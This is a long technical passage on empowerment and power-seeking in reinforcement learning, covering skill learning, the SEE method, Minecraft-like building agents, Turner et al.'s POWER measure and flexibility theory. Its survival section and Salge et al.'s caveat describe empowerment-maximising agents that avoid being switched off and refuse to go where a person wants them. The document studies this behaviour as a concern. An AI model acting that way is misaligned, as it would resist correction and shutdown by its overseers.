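*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) replaced the action sequences with skills. After each episode, a decoder predicts the skill's code from the starting and final states. The agent's reward increases with the probability the decoder assigns to the right code. With 30 equally likely codes, perfect identification gives a reward of log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits. To get this reward, the agent must make its skills end in different states.

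Gregor and colleagues compared skills with fixed action sequences in grids where a random push followed each step. In an open 6 by 6 grid with six-step behaviours, estimated empowerment was equivalent to 2.7 reachable states for fixed sequences and 5.8 for skills. In a 25 by 25 grid with four rooms and 25-step behaviours, it was equivalent to 4.7 states for fixed sequences and 45.9 for skills. An agent that ignores the pushes loses track of its position, especially over longer journeys.

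The choice can also change where a maximiser goes. In another of their grids, a narrow corridor led to an open square where a wrong move sent the agent to a trap. An agent that watched its position could cross the square safely, but fixed sequences of actions soon went wrong, so open-loop empowerment was highest in the corridor.

Gregor and colleagues found skill learning hard to combine with neural networks because the decoder and the policy each kept changing what the other had to learn. The reward also discouraged exploration, because the decoder could not yet identify which skill had led to an unfamiliar place. Training improved when they revised the decoder to predict individual actions from the final observation. On a 6 by 6 grid with three pushable blocks, the revised version reached an estimated empowerment equivalent to about 1,200 end states in 15 moves.

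Later skill-learning methods scaled to simulated robots but moved away from empowerment. Božić, Tadić and Nikolić (2022), in *Intrinsically motivated option learning*, retested one of them, *Diversity Is All You Need*, which runs a single skill for a whole episode and uses a decoder to infer the skill from every state visited. They trained 50 skills on Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, and none made it run. Instead, the robot held a different pose for each skill, sometimes lying on its back, and the decoder could distinguish the poses.

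Božić and colleagues attribute part of this failure to the missing outer problem. A robot that had to begin its next skill on its back could do little from there, so a reward for the empowerment of states would have discouraged the pose. If every skill starts from the same position, a robot can end one on its back without limiting what it can do in the next.

### Two policies that train each other

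*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji et al., October 2026) combines the inner and outer problems. Its method, Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), trains one policy to carry out skills and another to find good places to start them.

The skill policy receives a random code z at a starting state s₀ and keeps it until the end of the episode. A classifier sees s₀ and a later state s₊, and estimates how likely each code is to have led from one to the other. The skill policy's reward is

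log₂ [q(z|s₀,s₊) / p(z)]

where p(z) is the probability of the code before anything has happened. If the classifier gives the true code eight times its original probability, the reward is three bits. If the classifier has learned nothing from the outcome, the reward is zero. Averaged over codes and over later states, this reward is again a lower bound on mutual information, which gives a chain of inequalities:

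estimate from skills ≤ effective empowerment ≤ potential empowerment

Another network, the value function, learns to predict how much of this reward a skill will earn from a given state. The average of its predictions for eight random codes is the estimate of the state's empowerment. This estimate is the reward for the second policy, called the potential empowerment policy in the paper and the *seeking policy* in the rest of this section. The seeking policy never needs to run the skills to estimate a state's empowerment.

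Each training episode begins with 100 steps of the seeking policy. The agent then draws a code and follows a skill, for 300 steps in the robot simulations and up to 900 in the game Crafter. The agent therefore practises its skills in the places where the seeking policy takes it. As the skills improve, the estimates for those places rise and the seeking policy can be trained on a better guide to where the agent should go next.

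Ji and colleagues prove that each round of training maintains or raises the mutual information of the skills if the classifier is perfect and the policy improves exactly as the theory requires. They acknowledge that neural networks do not meet these conditions. The value function can overestimate or underestimate, so its output is an estimate of a lower bound and could be too high.

### The arena, the ball and the blocks

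Ji and colleagues tested SEE on the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, in a closed arena with a ball. When empowerment covered all 42 variables describing the robot and the ball, the seeking policy took the robot to the middle of the arena and kept it there, and the skills then moved it in different directions. When empowerment covered only the ball's position, the seeking policy took the robot to the ball, and the skills made it kick and dribble the ball to different places.

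A third test used BuilderBench, a simulation in which a robotic gripper starts far from three cubes in the corner of its play area. When empowerment was defined over the cubes' positions, the gripper moved behind them and waited, and its skills knocked them in different directions. In each test, the seeking policy stopped at a place where many skills were available. As with Klyubin and colleagues' pushable box, the choice of variables determined whether the ball was worth approaching.

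They compared SEE with two earlier methods that also train a policy to seek empowerment: Mohamed and Rezende's variational method, often called VIM, and LatentGCE, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2021. LatentGCE learns a simplified model of the world in which actions have linear effects and the noise is Gaussian, because a formula gives the capacity of such a channel directly.

VIM trained unstably and hardly moved the Ant in either version. With LatentGCE, the Ant also stayed still when all variables counted. In the ball version, it sometimes reached the ball but kicked it into the corner of the arena, where the ball can be sent in fewer directions. With both methods, the agent disturbed the cubes in BuilderBench but didn't stay close to them.

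This comparison favours SEE for several reasons besides its design. VIM has no public code and LatentGCE only partial code, so Ji and colleagues wrote their own versions. Both methods estimate open-loop empowerment, whereas SEE's skills can react. However, they checked their versions on two small problems, a pendulum and a ball in a box. LatentGCE correctly found the upright pendulum and the centre of the box, and VIM found neither, which matches what Zhao and colleagues had reported.

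### Which parts of the method mattered

Ji and colleagues also removed parts of SEE one at a time. In one test, they trained the seeking policy and the skills in separate episodes, both starting from the usual position. The skills still worked there, but the seeking policy no longer reached the centre of the arena, did not reliably reach the cubes, and collected few achievements in Crafter. The skills had not been trained in the places that the seeking policy needed to evaluate.

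Another test replaced SEE's classifier with a more flexible one. The original represents each state as a list of numbers and identifies a skill from the direction in which those numbers change. This favours skills that keep moving away from where they began. The flexible version gave higher empowerment estimates for the Ant but worse behaviour. In the ball version, its skills barely moved the ball, which visited 280 of the arena's 576 square-metre cells during training, compared with 539 under the normal method.

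Mutual information can be unbounded in a continuous world, so a flexible classifier can give skills a high score for tiny differences between them. In the robot simulations, SEE limits this by adding random noise to the classifier's input states. Ji and colleagues also judged the policies by outside measures, such as distance to the ball, because a high estimate alone might mean little.

The best way to train the classifier differed between worlds. Empowerment concerns what an agent can do from a particular starting state, so the classifier should learn from pairs of states in which the first is where a skill began. With the Ant, a classifier trained this way memorised the starting states, and the robot hardly moved. Ji and colleagues therefore used pairs from anywhere along a skill's path in the robot simulations, which fits the definition less closely. In Crafter, that looser method made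 the empowerment estimates collapse, although the agent still collected many achievements. They kept to the definition there by copying the state of the game and running fresh skills from the copy, which is easy in a simulator but not on a physical robot.

### Resources, tools and achievements in Crafter

In Crafter, the player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, drinks and fights. The agent sees only part of the world, encoded as 1,345 numbers, and can choose from 17 actions. The game has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, making a pickaxe and defeating a zombie. Ji and colleagues used these to measure the agent's progress but never to reward the agent.

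After 10⁹ training steps, the agent unlocked an average of 7 to 8 of the 22 achievements per episode, across five training runs each tested in 128 new worlds. Its estimated empowerment also rose during training. The best earlier result the researchers found for a method that explores without the game's rewards was about 5.5 achievements after the same number of steps. The test did not include VIM or LatentGCE, so it does not show how the agent compares with other ways of maximising empowerment.

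The equal step counts also leave out some of SEE's computation. The copied games added 900 million simulator steps to the agent's billion counted steps, and these extra steps trained only the classifier. The achievement count covers the whole episode, including the long period in which the agent follows a random skill, so it measures the two policies together.

In one episode the paper describes, the seeking policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword in the first 100 steps. Different skills then continued from that same point, including making a pickaxe, collecting stone, building a furnace, planting a sapling, sleeping and defeating an enemy. An agent with wood and a table nearby can reach more combinations of possessions than an empty-handed agent in a field. Ji and colleagues describe the seeking policy as gathering empowerment and the skills as spending it.

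The researchers' decision to count only the agent's inventory contributed a lot to this result. That measure favours gathering and crafting, which account for many of the game's achievements, though the agent still had to discover how to obtain wood and what to make from it. The experiment doesn't show that an agent counting everything it could see would also have gathered resources.

Some of the achievements also depended on exploration under a reward that was not quite empowerment. SEE makes the skill reward a lower bound on empowerment by subtracting a term that reflects how well the outcome fits codes in general. This term discourages exploration, so Ji and colleagues left it out at first and phased it in between 600 million and 1.6 billion steps. At one billion steps, it had 40% of its full weight. An agent trained with the full term from the start unlocked far fewer achievements. An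 agent trained without it unlocked the most, more than nine, but its value function no longer estimated a bound on empowerment.

### Survival and shelter

The agents in Crafter also learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons. A dead agent has no empowerment, so maximising empowerment also favours survival. This side effect would be less desirable in a machine that people may need to switch off. Ji and colleagues also trained an agent that received one point for every step it stayed alive. They report that it learned only survival skills and none of the more complex crafting. This is to be expected, since a survival reward gives an agent no reason to make a pickaxe unless the pickaxe helps it live longer. However, the paper gives no figures for this comparison, so it is unclear which agent survived longer or how much their crafting differed.

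Early in training, an agent facing enemies at night surrounded itself with plants and crafting tables, which Ji and colleagues call a house. The main examples of tool use, building and fighting each come from a single training run. Selected episodes from the other four runs also show agents placing objects around themselves, but Ji and colleagues do not report how often this happened or whether it continued later in training.

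It is also uncertain whether the agent built houses to gain empowerment. Ji and colleagues list house building among the skills the agent carries out after the seeking policy has finished. The skill policy is rewarded for making the codes distinguishable, and placing a plant or a table changes the inventory. A wall of tables could therefore be protection, a by-product of using up materials in a recognisable way, or both. If the houses date from the first 600 million steps, they also appeared before the skill reward included any of the term that makes it a bound.

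### Stairs, bridges and dams

An older experiment gives clearer evidence that maximising empowerment can itself lead an agent to change its surroundings. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) placed an agent in a small three-dimensional world of earth blocks inspired by Minecraft. The agent could walk, pick up one block at a time, and place or destroy it. At each turn, it chose the action that led to the state with the highest estimated 15-step empowerment.

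The agent had a perfect model of a deterministic world, and outcomes differed only in the agent's own position, so it only had to count the places it could reach. Twelve actions over 15 steps give more than 10¹⁶ sequences, so it tried 1,000 random ones and counted the different places where they ended. This method can miss places that few sequences reach, so it tends to underestimate empowerment. It also adds some randomness to the agent's choices, which Salge and colleagues found helped it leave positions where every single step looked worse than staying put.

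Agents with three different bodies followed the same rule, and none had a reward for building or digging. One that could climb a single block usually dug down and used the earth to build a staircase to the upper levels. One that could fly removed blocks, which were only obstacles to it. One that could neither climb nor fly usually stayed where it was, because it could not have got out of a hole.

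In a world divided by a stream of lava, the climbing agent usually took a block of earth, carried it to the stream and used it as a bridge. It could do this by comparing only the states one step ahead, because picking up the block increased the number of places it could reach within the next 15 steps, and placing the block increased the number again. In another world, lava spread across the ground from one corner. The agent most often built a small island. In other trials it dug a cave and closed the roof, or stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. It did not die in any of about 50 trials.

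Salge and colleagues could attribute this building to empowerment more directly than Ji and colleagues can, because their agents chose every action by a single rule and they recorded the estimated empowerment of each option. In a typical run, the climbing agent's empowerment rose steadily for about 700 turns as it worked on its staircase. They also calculated how much empowerment agents with two other bodies would have had in the same spot, and found that the finished staircase gave the climber more than either of them. Ji and colleagues report no comparable measurement for the houses in Crafter, such as the agent's estimated empowerment with and without the walls.

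## The argument that empowerment prepares an agent for an unknown goal

The climbing agent that spent about 700 turns on a staircase had nothing to fetch from the upper levels. The staircase would be useful only if a later task took the agent up there. Researchers who recommend seeking empowerment before there is a goal are betting that this kind of preparation usually turns out to be useful.

### The claim and its premises

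Klyubin and colleagues suggested, as a rule of thumb, that anyone who does not know what to do should choose actions that lead to more status, money, power and control. Jung and colleagues turned this into a claim about speed, arguing that an agent waiting in a highly empowered state can reach many different places quickly if an emergency arises. Their example is a goalkeeper who faces a penalty kick without knowing anything about the kicker's habits, and therefore stands in the middle of the goal.

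Salge and colleagues begin with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open. People reach this preference without imagining their whole lives with and without the corkscrew. The common element in such preferences is what Salge and colleagues call preparedness. They treat empowerment as a stand-in for preparedness, which they treat in turn as a stand-in for an organism's prospects of surviving and reproducing. For machines, they hypothesise that a motive to gain empowerment produces behaviour that helps with a range of goals. They leave open when this is true, but they name one clear exception. An agent that maximises empowerment will not go to a state with low empowerment, even if someone wants it there.

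An agent can be prepared through its position or through what it has learned. The goalkeeper in the middle is in a good position. A goalkeeper who has practised diving to both sides has skills that help from any starting point. The original claim is about position, because it compares states. It rests on four premises:

1. The goal will concern something the agent can influence.
2. It may be any of many goals, and no small group of them is much likelier than the rest.
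3. The more distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach, the likelier it is to achieve whichever goal comes.
4. Gaining those options costs little.

All four premises hold for the goalkeeper. The shot will come somewhere near the goal, it may go to either side, the keeper can cover more of the goal from the middle, and standing there has no disadvantage. If the keeper knows that the kicker favours the left corner, the second premise fails and the keeper should move left, even though the keeper could still dive to more places from the middle.

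*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* describes a case where the first premise fails completely. A person has three steps and four possible goals, and a machine decides which controls respond. If the machine connects a board of seven switches, the person has 9 bits of empowerment but cannot reach any goal. If it connects the goal controls instead, the person can reach all four but has only 3.70 bits. The gap in empowerment grows without limit as the board gets more switches or the person gets more steps.

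### Expected optimal value

To test the other premises, one needs a measure of how well prepared an agent is. A task is hidden if the agent learns what it is only after making choices with lasting effects. The agent first moves to some state s. Chance then picks a task R from a distribution D, the agent learns which task it is, and from then on it acts as well as possible. The *expected optimal value* of s is the best return attainable from there, averaged over the tasks:

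V(s) = average over R in D of [max over π of the return of policy π from s on task R]

The maximum is inside the average because the agent chooses its policy after learning the task. For example, suppose the task is to be in one particular cell out of twelve, all equally likely, and the agent can reliably reach eight of them. Its expected optimal value is 8/12, or 0.67. An agent that had to choose its destination before learning the task would succeed with probability 1/12.

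For tasks of this kind, where the agent either ends in outcome g or fails, the formula becomes

V(s) = Σ w(g) · max over π of P(g | π, s)

where w(g) is the probability that g is the goal. Empowerment depends on the same probabilities P(g | π, s), but w(g) does not appear in it. Its maximisation sets weights on the agent's behaviours, choosing whichever weights make the outcomes most informative, and these need not resemble the frequencies of any real tasks.

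### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They start from the same average, which they call average optimal value, and make two adjustments:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · average over R in D of [V_R(s) − R(s)]

Here V_R(s) is the best discounted return from s under the reward function R, and γ is the discount factor. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s at the start, which the agent can't affect. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

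The following table compares the measures for an agent that can move in one step to any of n states and stay there. The third column gives the agent's chance of reaching the goal if the goal is equally likely to be any of sixteen states. The fourth gives its POWER if each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent goes to whichever of its n states has the highest reward, and the highest of n such draws averages n/(n + 1).

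| Options (n) | Empowerment | Success with one target among 16 | POWER with uniform rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 3 bits | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 4 bits | 1.00 | 0.94 |

All three measures rank these states in the same order, but they differ in how much they increase with extra options. Going from eight options to sixteen adds one bit of empowerment, doubles the chance of hitting a single target, and raises POWER by only 0.05, since the best of eight random rewards is already close to the maximum.

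This matters when the agent faces a gamble. One action might lead for certain to a state with four options, while another leads with equal probability to a state with one option or sixteen. Both give 2 bits on average, so an agent that maximises expected empowerment is indifferent between them. The gamble is much better if there is a single target, with a 0.53 chance of reaching it against 0.25, but worse if rewards are uniformly distributed, with an expected best reward of 0.72 against 0.80. The logarithm in empowerment therefore implies an attitude to risk, and whether that attitude suits the agent depends on the tasks.

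Turner and colleagues argue that POWER is better suited than empowerment to comparing states in this way. In one of their examples, a state's n-step empowerment differs between odd and even n, so it doesn't converge as the horizon grows, whereas POWER approaches a limit as γ approaches 1. In another, an agent passes through an intermediate state on its way to a final one. In one version of this world, the agent can choose the best intermediate state and the best final state independently, while in a second version it can't always have both. Empowerment is the same in both versions at every horizon, because it depends only on where the agent can end up. Turner and colleagues note that treating the whole path as the outcome might fix this.

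Like potential empowerment, POWER and expected optimal value assume the agent knows what to do. As Turner and colleagues point out, there is a policy under which the reader buys a winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the reader has the power to win. How good a position is depends partly on how much the agent has learned. Turner and colleagues describe a world where the agent can go left or right and has an astronomical number of actions. On the left, half the actions lead to one destination and half to another. On the right, nearly all lead to the same destination, and two particular actions lead to two others. An agent that has never found those two actions has two usable options on the left and one on the right. With uniform rewards, left is worth 0.67 to this agent and right is worth 0.50. An agent that knows every action gets 0.67 on the left and 0.75 on the right,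 so it should go right.

### Three choices between rooms

An agent has to enter one of two rooms. It learns which cell it has to reach only after the door locks behind it. In a "reliable" room, it can get to any cell it chooses.

| Where the goal may be | Room | Empowerment | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of 12 cells, equally likely | 8 reliable cells | 3 bits | 0.67 |
| | 4 reliable cells | 2 bits | 0.33 |
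| 70% in the small room, 30% in the large one | 8 reliable cells | 3 bits | 0.30 |
| | 4 reliable cells | 2 bits | 0.70 |
| Any of 20 cells, equally likely | 4 reliable cells | 2 bits | 0.20 |
| | 16 unreliable cells | 1.17 bits | 0.425 |

In the first choice, an agent that maximizes empowerment picks the right room. The same holds in any world without noise where the goal is equally likely to be any of N outcomes and those N include every outcome the agent can reach. An agent with empowerment E can then reach 2^E outcomes, so its chance of success is 2^E/N. An agent with more empowerment is always more likely to succeed, so under these conditions the third premise is true without exception.

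In the second choice, the rooms and their empowerment are unchanged, but the goal probabilities are different. Each cell in the small room is now the goal 17.5% of the time, and each cell in the large room 3.75% of the time. The agent should enter the small room, although it can do only half as many things there. The small room is the better choice when each of its cells is more than twice as likely to be the goal as a cell in the large room.

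Turner and colleagues proved a theorem about how unusual such cases are. It covers any distribution of rewards and every way of reshuffling which states get which rewards. If one state offers a copy of every useful option that a second state offers, at least as many reshuffles give the first state more POWER than the second as give it less. An option is a pattern of visits to states, and it is useful if some reward function makes it strictly better than all the others.

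The same kind of count works for the rooms. There are 495 ways to distribute four likely cells and eight unlikely ones over the two rooms. The small room is the better choice only if it contains at least three of the four likely cells, which happens in 33 arrangements. The large room is better in the other 462, or 93%. But this percentage is not a probability, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements may be much more common in practice than others. For example, if an agent's owner does most of their work in the small room, the agent faces one of the 33 arrangements that favor that room.

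The third choice is a stronger objection to the argument, because the goals are uniform again. In the large room, the agent lands on the cell it aims for half the time and otherwise on a cell chosen at random from all sixteen. The random cell is sometimes the right one, so the agent reaches its target with probability 1/2 + 1/32 = 0.531. The room contains sixteen of the twenty possible goals, so the chance of success is 0.8 × 0.531 = 0.425. This is more than twice the chance in the reliable room, which is 0.2 because the agent always reaches a goal in that room but the goal is there only one time in five.

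Empowerment is nevertheless lower in the large room. When all sixteen targets are equally likely, the final cell has an entropy of 4 bits. Knowing which cell the agent aimed for still leaves 2.83 bits of uncertainty, because a miss can land anywhere. Empowerment is the difference, 1.17 bits.

The difference here comes entirely from the pattern of misses. If every miss landed on the cell next to the target instead of a random one, with the same hit rate, the remaining uncertainty would fall to 1.00 bit and empowerment would rise to 3.00 bits, but the chance of success would still be 0.425. Predictable misses let the receiver of a message work out what the sender probably meant, but they don't help an agent that has to be in a particular cell.

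The measures agree again if the agent gets a second attempt. Suppose it can stay where it is after a hit and try again after a miss. It then reaches its target 78% of the time, for a success rate of 0.62, and the large room has at least 2.38 bits of closed-loop empowerment, more than the reliable room. Noise therefore weakens the argument less when the agent has time to correct its mistakes and the horizon is long enough to include the corrections.

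### What a high success rate implies

The disagreement in the third choice has a limit, because an agent cannot be good at many different goals with very little empowerment. *Goal Revelation* gives a bound for N equally likely goals, assuming that the agent cannot meet two of them at once and has not already met any at the start. If P is the average chance of success, and is at least the 1/N of a random guess, then

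E(s) ≥ log₂ N − h(P) − (1 − P) log₂(N − 1)

where h(P) = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P). Empowerment here is closed-loop, with the whole path as the outcome. The bound comes from imagining an observer who watches the agent and guesses its goal by checking which goal it has met. If the agent usually succeeds, the observer is usually right, so the path must carry information about the goal. That information can only have got there through the agent's actions.

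With twenty goals, a success rate of 0.425 requires at least 0.90 bits of empowerment, and a rate of 0.20 requires at least 0.20 bits. The rooms have 1.17 and 2 bits respectively, so both satisfy the bound, even though the room with more empowerment has the lower success rate. Success on every goal requires log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits. High empowerment is therefore necessary for an agent that has to be ready for nearly any goal, but it is not sufficient.

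The paper also tested how often the two rankings differ in randomly generated worlds, rather than in designed counterexamples. The simulation generated 1,000 worlds of 50 states each. In every state, eight actions led to five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities, and each outcome was equally likely to be the goal. The researchers compared the ranking by empowerment with one equivalent, in this setting, to ranking by average success. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.58, so the rankings put about 79% of pairs of states in the same order.

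This is much better than chance. The test favoured empowerment by making every outcome a possible goal, but it also made the task harder by giving the agent only one noisy action and no opportunity to correct it. A language model did the derivations and wrote the code under one author's direction, and the authors take full responsibility for the paper.

Other results use empowerment to draw conclusions about reward, including the guarantee that Ji and colleagues proved of about a third of a unit of reward for each bit. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also relates empowerment to average reward, in a setting where an assistant tries to increase a person's influence so that they can solve tasks in fewer steps. The third pair of rooms shows that, without further assumptions about noise and tasks, no such result can guarantee that the more empowered state is better in every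 world, even with uniform goals.

### Capacity as the cost of not knowing

One way to represent ignorance of the goal is to treat all goals as equally likely. Another is to prepare for whichever goal would be hardest. The redundancy-capacity theorem gives channel capacity an exact worst-case interpretation of this second kind.

The theorem comes from data compression. A code gives short descriptions to outcomes that its designer expects often and long descriptions to the rest. If the designer expects the distribution q but the outcomes follow p, the descriptions are on average D(p‖q) bits longer than they need to be. This excess is the redundancy. A designer who knows only that p is one of several distributions can choose q so that the largest possible redundancy is as small as it can be. That smallest worst case equals the capacity of the channel whose inputs select among the distributions:

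max over p(z) of I(S;Z) = min over q of max over z of D(p(s|z)‖q(s))

This is the radius from Ji and colleagues' geometry, here interpreted as the number of extra bits needed to describe where the agent ends up when its target is unknown. In a room with eight cells the agent can reliably reach, that number is 3.

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, apply the theorem to an agent that learns skills before it has a reward. They represent each policy by its state distribution, the share of discounted time it spends in each state. The agent starts with some distribution ρ. An adversary then chooses a reward r for every state, and the agent adapts by moving to a new distribution ρ*. Its cost is

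regret of ρ* under r + D(ρ*‖ρ)

Regret is the difference between the best attainable average reward and the reward the agent gets after adapting. The second term is a penalty for how far the agent has moved. The agent picks the ρ* that minimises the total.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the starting distribution with the lowest worst-case cost is the average state distribution of the skills that maximise mutual information. The agent produces it by picking one of those skills at random, with the learned probabilities, and following it. The worst-case cost from this start equals the maximum mutual information, because the adversary can make the rewards so large that any regret would exceed the cost of moving. The agent must then go all the way to the best policy, so the adversary chooses the reward whose best policy is farthest away.

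In the eight-cell room, ignoring travel time, the starting behavior that is best in the worst case spends an eighth of the time in each cell, and adapting it to any single rewarded cell takes 3 bits. An agent that expects one cell to be the goal 70% of the time might instead spend 70% of its time there and divide the rest among the other seven.

| Starting distribution | Cost for the favoured cell | Cost for any other cell | Average cost if the favoured cell is the goal 70% of the time |
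|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| 70% in the favoured cell | 0.51 bits | 4.54 bits | 1.72 bits |

The even start is safer, but the uneven start does much better on average if the expectation is correct. Eysenbach and colleagues draw the same contrast between skill learning and meta-learning, which trains an agent on a collection of tasks so that it adapts quickly to new ones. Meta-learning usually aims for good average performance and needs the training tasks to achieve it. Skill learning has no tasks to learn from, so preparing for the worst possible task is a reasonable aim.

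The theorem identifies the best starting behaviour for a learner in a given environment. It gives no reason to seek out states with more empowerment, and if used for that purpose it would favour states with less, because the penalty for not knowing which options will be needed grows with the number of options. The worst-case penalty is 3 bits in the eight-cell room, 2 bits in the four-cell room, and zero in a cell with no exits, where there is nothing to adapt. The theorem leaves out what the options are worth, because it measures regret only against the best policy available in the same environment.

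It also makes the strong assumptions that there are finitely many states and actions, that the reward depends only on the state, and that the agent can represent every policy. Adaptation is equivalent to one step of an idealised learning rule that moves directly through the space of state distributions. A real agent adjusts a network's parameters, has to collect data to learn which adjustments help, and may find a nearby state distribution hard to reach. Eysenbach and colleagues call their model of adaptation "somewhat unrealistic", so fine-tuning experiments are needed to test whether the advantage holds in practice.

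### The policies that skills leave out

An agent could also skip adaptation and try each of its skills, keeping whichever earns the most reward. This would work on every task only if the skills included a best policy for every reward, and Eysenbach and colleagues prove that in general they don't.

Every reward function has a best policy at a corner of the polytope of possible state distributions, and every corner is best for some reward function. The skills that maximise mutual information are always at corners, so each is the best policy for some task. But a world with |S| states and |A| actions can have as many as |A| to the power |S| corners, while the number of distinct skills is at most |S|. With ten states and four actions, there are at most ten distinct skills for up to about a million corners. The limit on skills applies only if the corners do not happen to lie at equal distances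 from a common centre, as points on a circle do. Extra codes only select copies of skills the agent already has.

An example shows which policies are missing. Suppose the agent is in a building with a west wing and an east wing joined by a corridor, and has three basic behaviours and mixtures of them.

| Behaviour | West wing | East wing | Corridor | Distance from the starting distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
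| Work in the west | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0.90 bits |
| Work in the east | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0.90 bits |
| Patrol | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.74 bits |

Mutual information is highest, at 0.90 bits, when the agent uses only the first two behaviours, equally often. The starting distribution is then 45% west, 45% east and 10% corridor. Patrolling is closer to this distribution than the other two behaviours are, so including it would make the skills harder to tell apart. If the eventual task rewards time in the corridor, an agent choosing between its two skills receives 0.1 per unit of time, while patrolling would have given it 0.5.

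The same numbers show why the starting distribution can be good even though the set of skills is incomplete. If the agent starts from the average of its skills, it is closer to the patrol than to either of the behaviours it has practised. Skill learning has therefore prepared it for the corridor task if it can adapt its behaviour from that average, but not if it can only choose among the skills it has learned.

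### Flexibility and commitment

Economists have studied the value of open options without any reference to information. David Kreps, in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), considered a person who chooses a menu now and an item from it later. He assumed that a menu is never worse than a smaller menu it contains. He also assumed that if adding some items to a menu makes no difference, adding them to a larger menu that contains it makes no difference either. Together with a consistent ranking of menus, these assumptions imply that the person chooses as if they had a list of possible future tastes and valued a menu x by

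V(x) = Σ over tastes k of [max over items z in x of U_k(z)]

where U_k(z) is the value of item z under taste k. This has the same form as expected optimal value, with tastes in place of tasks. The number of items on the menu does not appear. Ten similar red wines may be worth less than one red and one white to a host who does not know what the guests will eat.

In one situation, an agent can prefer more options without knowing anything about its goals. If it can do everything from state A that it can do from state B, and more, then A is at least as good as B for every task and therefore for every distribution of tasks. Empowerment is also at least as high in A, because adding inputs to a channel cannot reduce its capacity. For example, a closed door that the agent can open without effort is better than a wall. The room examples are difficult because neither room offers every option the other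 does, so the agent gives up some goals whichever door it chooses.

The fourth premise can fail because keeping every option open usually takes time or effort. In the example with rooms of eight and four reliable cells, the agent could wait in the hall between them until it hears the goal. It could then head for any of the twelve cells, but it would arrive before the deadline only with probability r, and would otherwise still be in the hall when time ran out. If the goals are uniform, committing to the large room succeeds with probability 0.67, so the agent should wait if r is above 0.67 and commit if it is below. If 70% of the goals are in the small room, the threshold is 0.70, and below it the agent should commit to the small room. In general, committing is better when the probability that a single room contains the goal is higher than the probability of reaching the goal in time after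 waiting.

An agent that maximises empowerment would wait only if r were above 0.84, because its empowerment is r log₂ 12, or 3.58r bits, in the hall and 3 bits in the large room. At r = 0.8, it would give up its flexibility too early, locking itself in the large room and succeeding 67% of the time when it could have waited and succeeded 80% of the time.

An agent can also make the opposite error and keep collecting options after it has learned its goal. Turner and colleagues describe a fork where one road lets the agent settle in any of three places and the other gives access to only two of them. With independent uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, POWER is 0.75 on the first road and 0.67 on the second. But if the agent already knows its reward function, the second road is the better choice with probability 2/3, because it reaches its two places more directly and the first road is worth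 taking only if the third place is the best.

Sometimes an extra option is harmful. A person trying to stop smoking may prefer a house without cigarettes, which contradicts Kreps's assumption that a larger menu is never worse. In a negotiation, a buyer who has no authority to pay more than a certain price may get a better deal than one who could pay more, because the seller knows that holding out is pointless. An empowerment calculation that holds the seller's behaviour fixed cannot show this gain, since removing an action from a fixed channel never raises its capacity.

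## Tests of whether empowerment helps once a goal arrives

A direct test of the goalkeeper's strategy would have an agent move around without a task, learn a randomly drawn goal, and then pursue it from wherever it is. To isolate the effect of the agent's position, every agent would need to be equally good at reaching goals, for example by using a planner that knows all the shortest routes.

Researchers usually run a different experiment, in which they train an agent without a task, keep some of what it has learned, return it to the usual starting point and measure how quickly it masters a task. This tests how well the earlier training prepared the agent to learn. The closest evidence on whether the agent's position helps when a goal arrives comes from calculations, such as Klyubin and colleagues' maze and the 1,000 random worlds in *Goal Revelation*.

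### Pre-training on empowerment in a grid world

Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, tested an agent in a grid world where it could step in four directions or wait. They calculated the empowerment of every cell and trained a network to collect those values as reward, in episodes of 32 steps. They then continued training the same network (fine-tuning) with a reward for reaching a goal cell instead, and left the rest of the world unchanged.

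They first had to choose a horizon. At 32 steps the agent could reach most of the grid from anywhere, so empowerment hardly varied between cells. Their solution, *discounted empowerment*, adds up the empowerment at every horizon and gives longer horizons less weight:

E_λ(s) = Σ from k = 0 to H of λᵏ · Eₖ₊₁(s)

Here Eₖ₊₁(s) is the empowerment of s with a horizon of k + 1 steps, λ is 0.95 and H is 32. Horizons long enough to give every cell the same empowerment add the same amount to each cell's total, so only shorter horizons affect how cells rank. In the nine-cell corridor, for example, discounted empowerment is 3.6 bits higher in the middle than at the ends. The total is a weighted sum of capacities, so it cannot be converted into a number of outcomes the agent can choose among.

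In this grid, pre-training with a single fixed horizon helped less when the horizon was very short or very long. With discounting, the value of λ, which sets the weights, made little difference.

Schneider and colleagues compared pre-trained agents with agents trained from scratch, using several learning algorithms. REINFORCE, the simplest, makes the actions from high-scoring episodes more likely. Its estimates are noisy, but subtracting a baseline (a prediction of the usual score) from each score reduces the noise. Actor-critic methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate how well the agent is doing during an episode. PPO is an actor-critic method that limits how far the policy can move in each update. DQN learns a value for each action and reuses past experience.

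| Algorithm | Input | Goals during fine-tuning | Effect of pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Agent's position | One goal per run | Clearly faster learning |
| REINFORCE with baseline | Agent's position | One goal per run | Clearly faster learning |
| Actor-critic | Agent's position | One goal per run | Faster learning, by a smaller margin |
| PPO | Image showing agent and goal | New random goal each episode | No clear gain |
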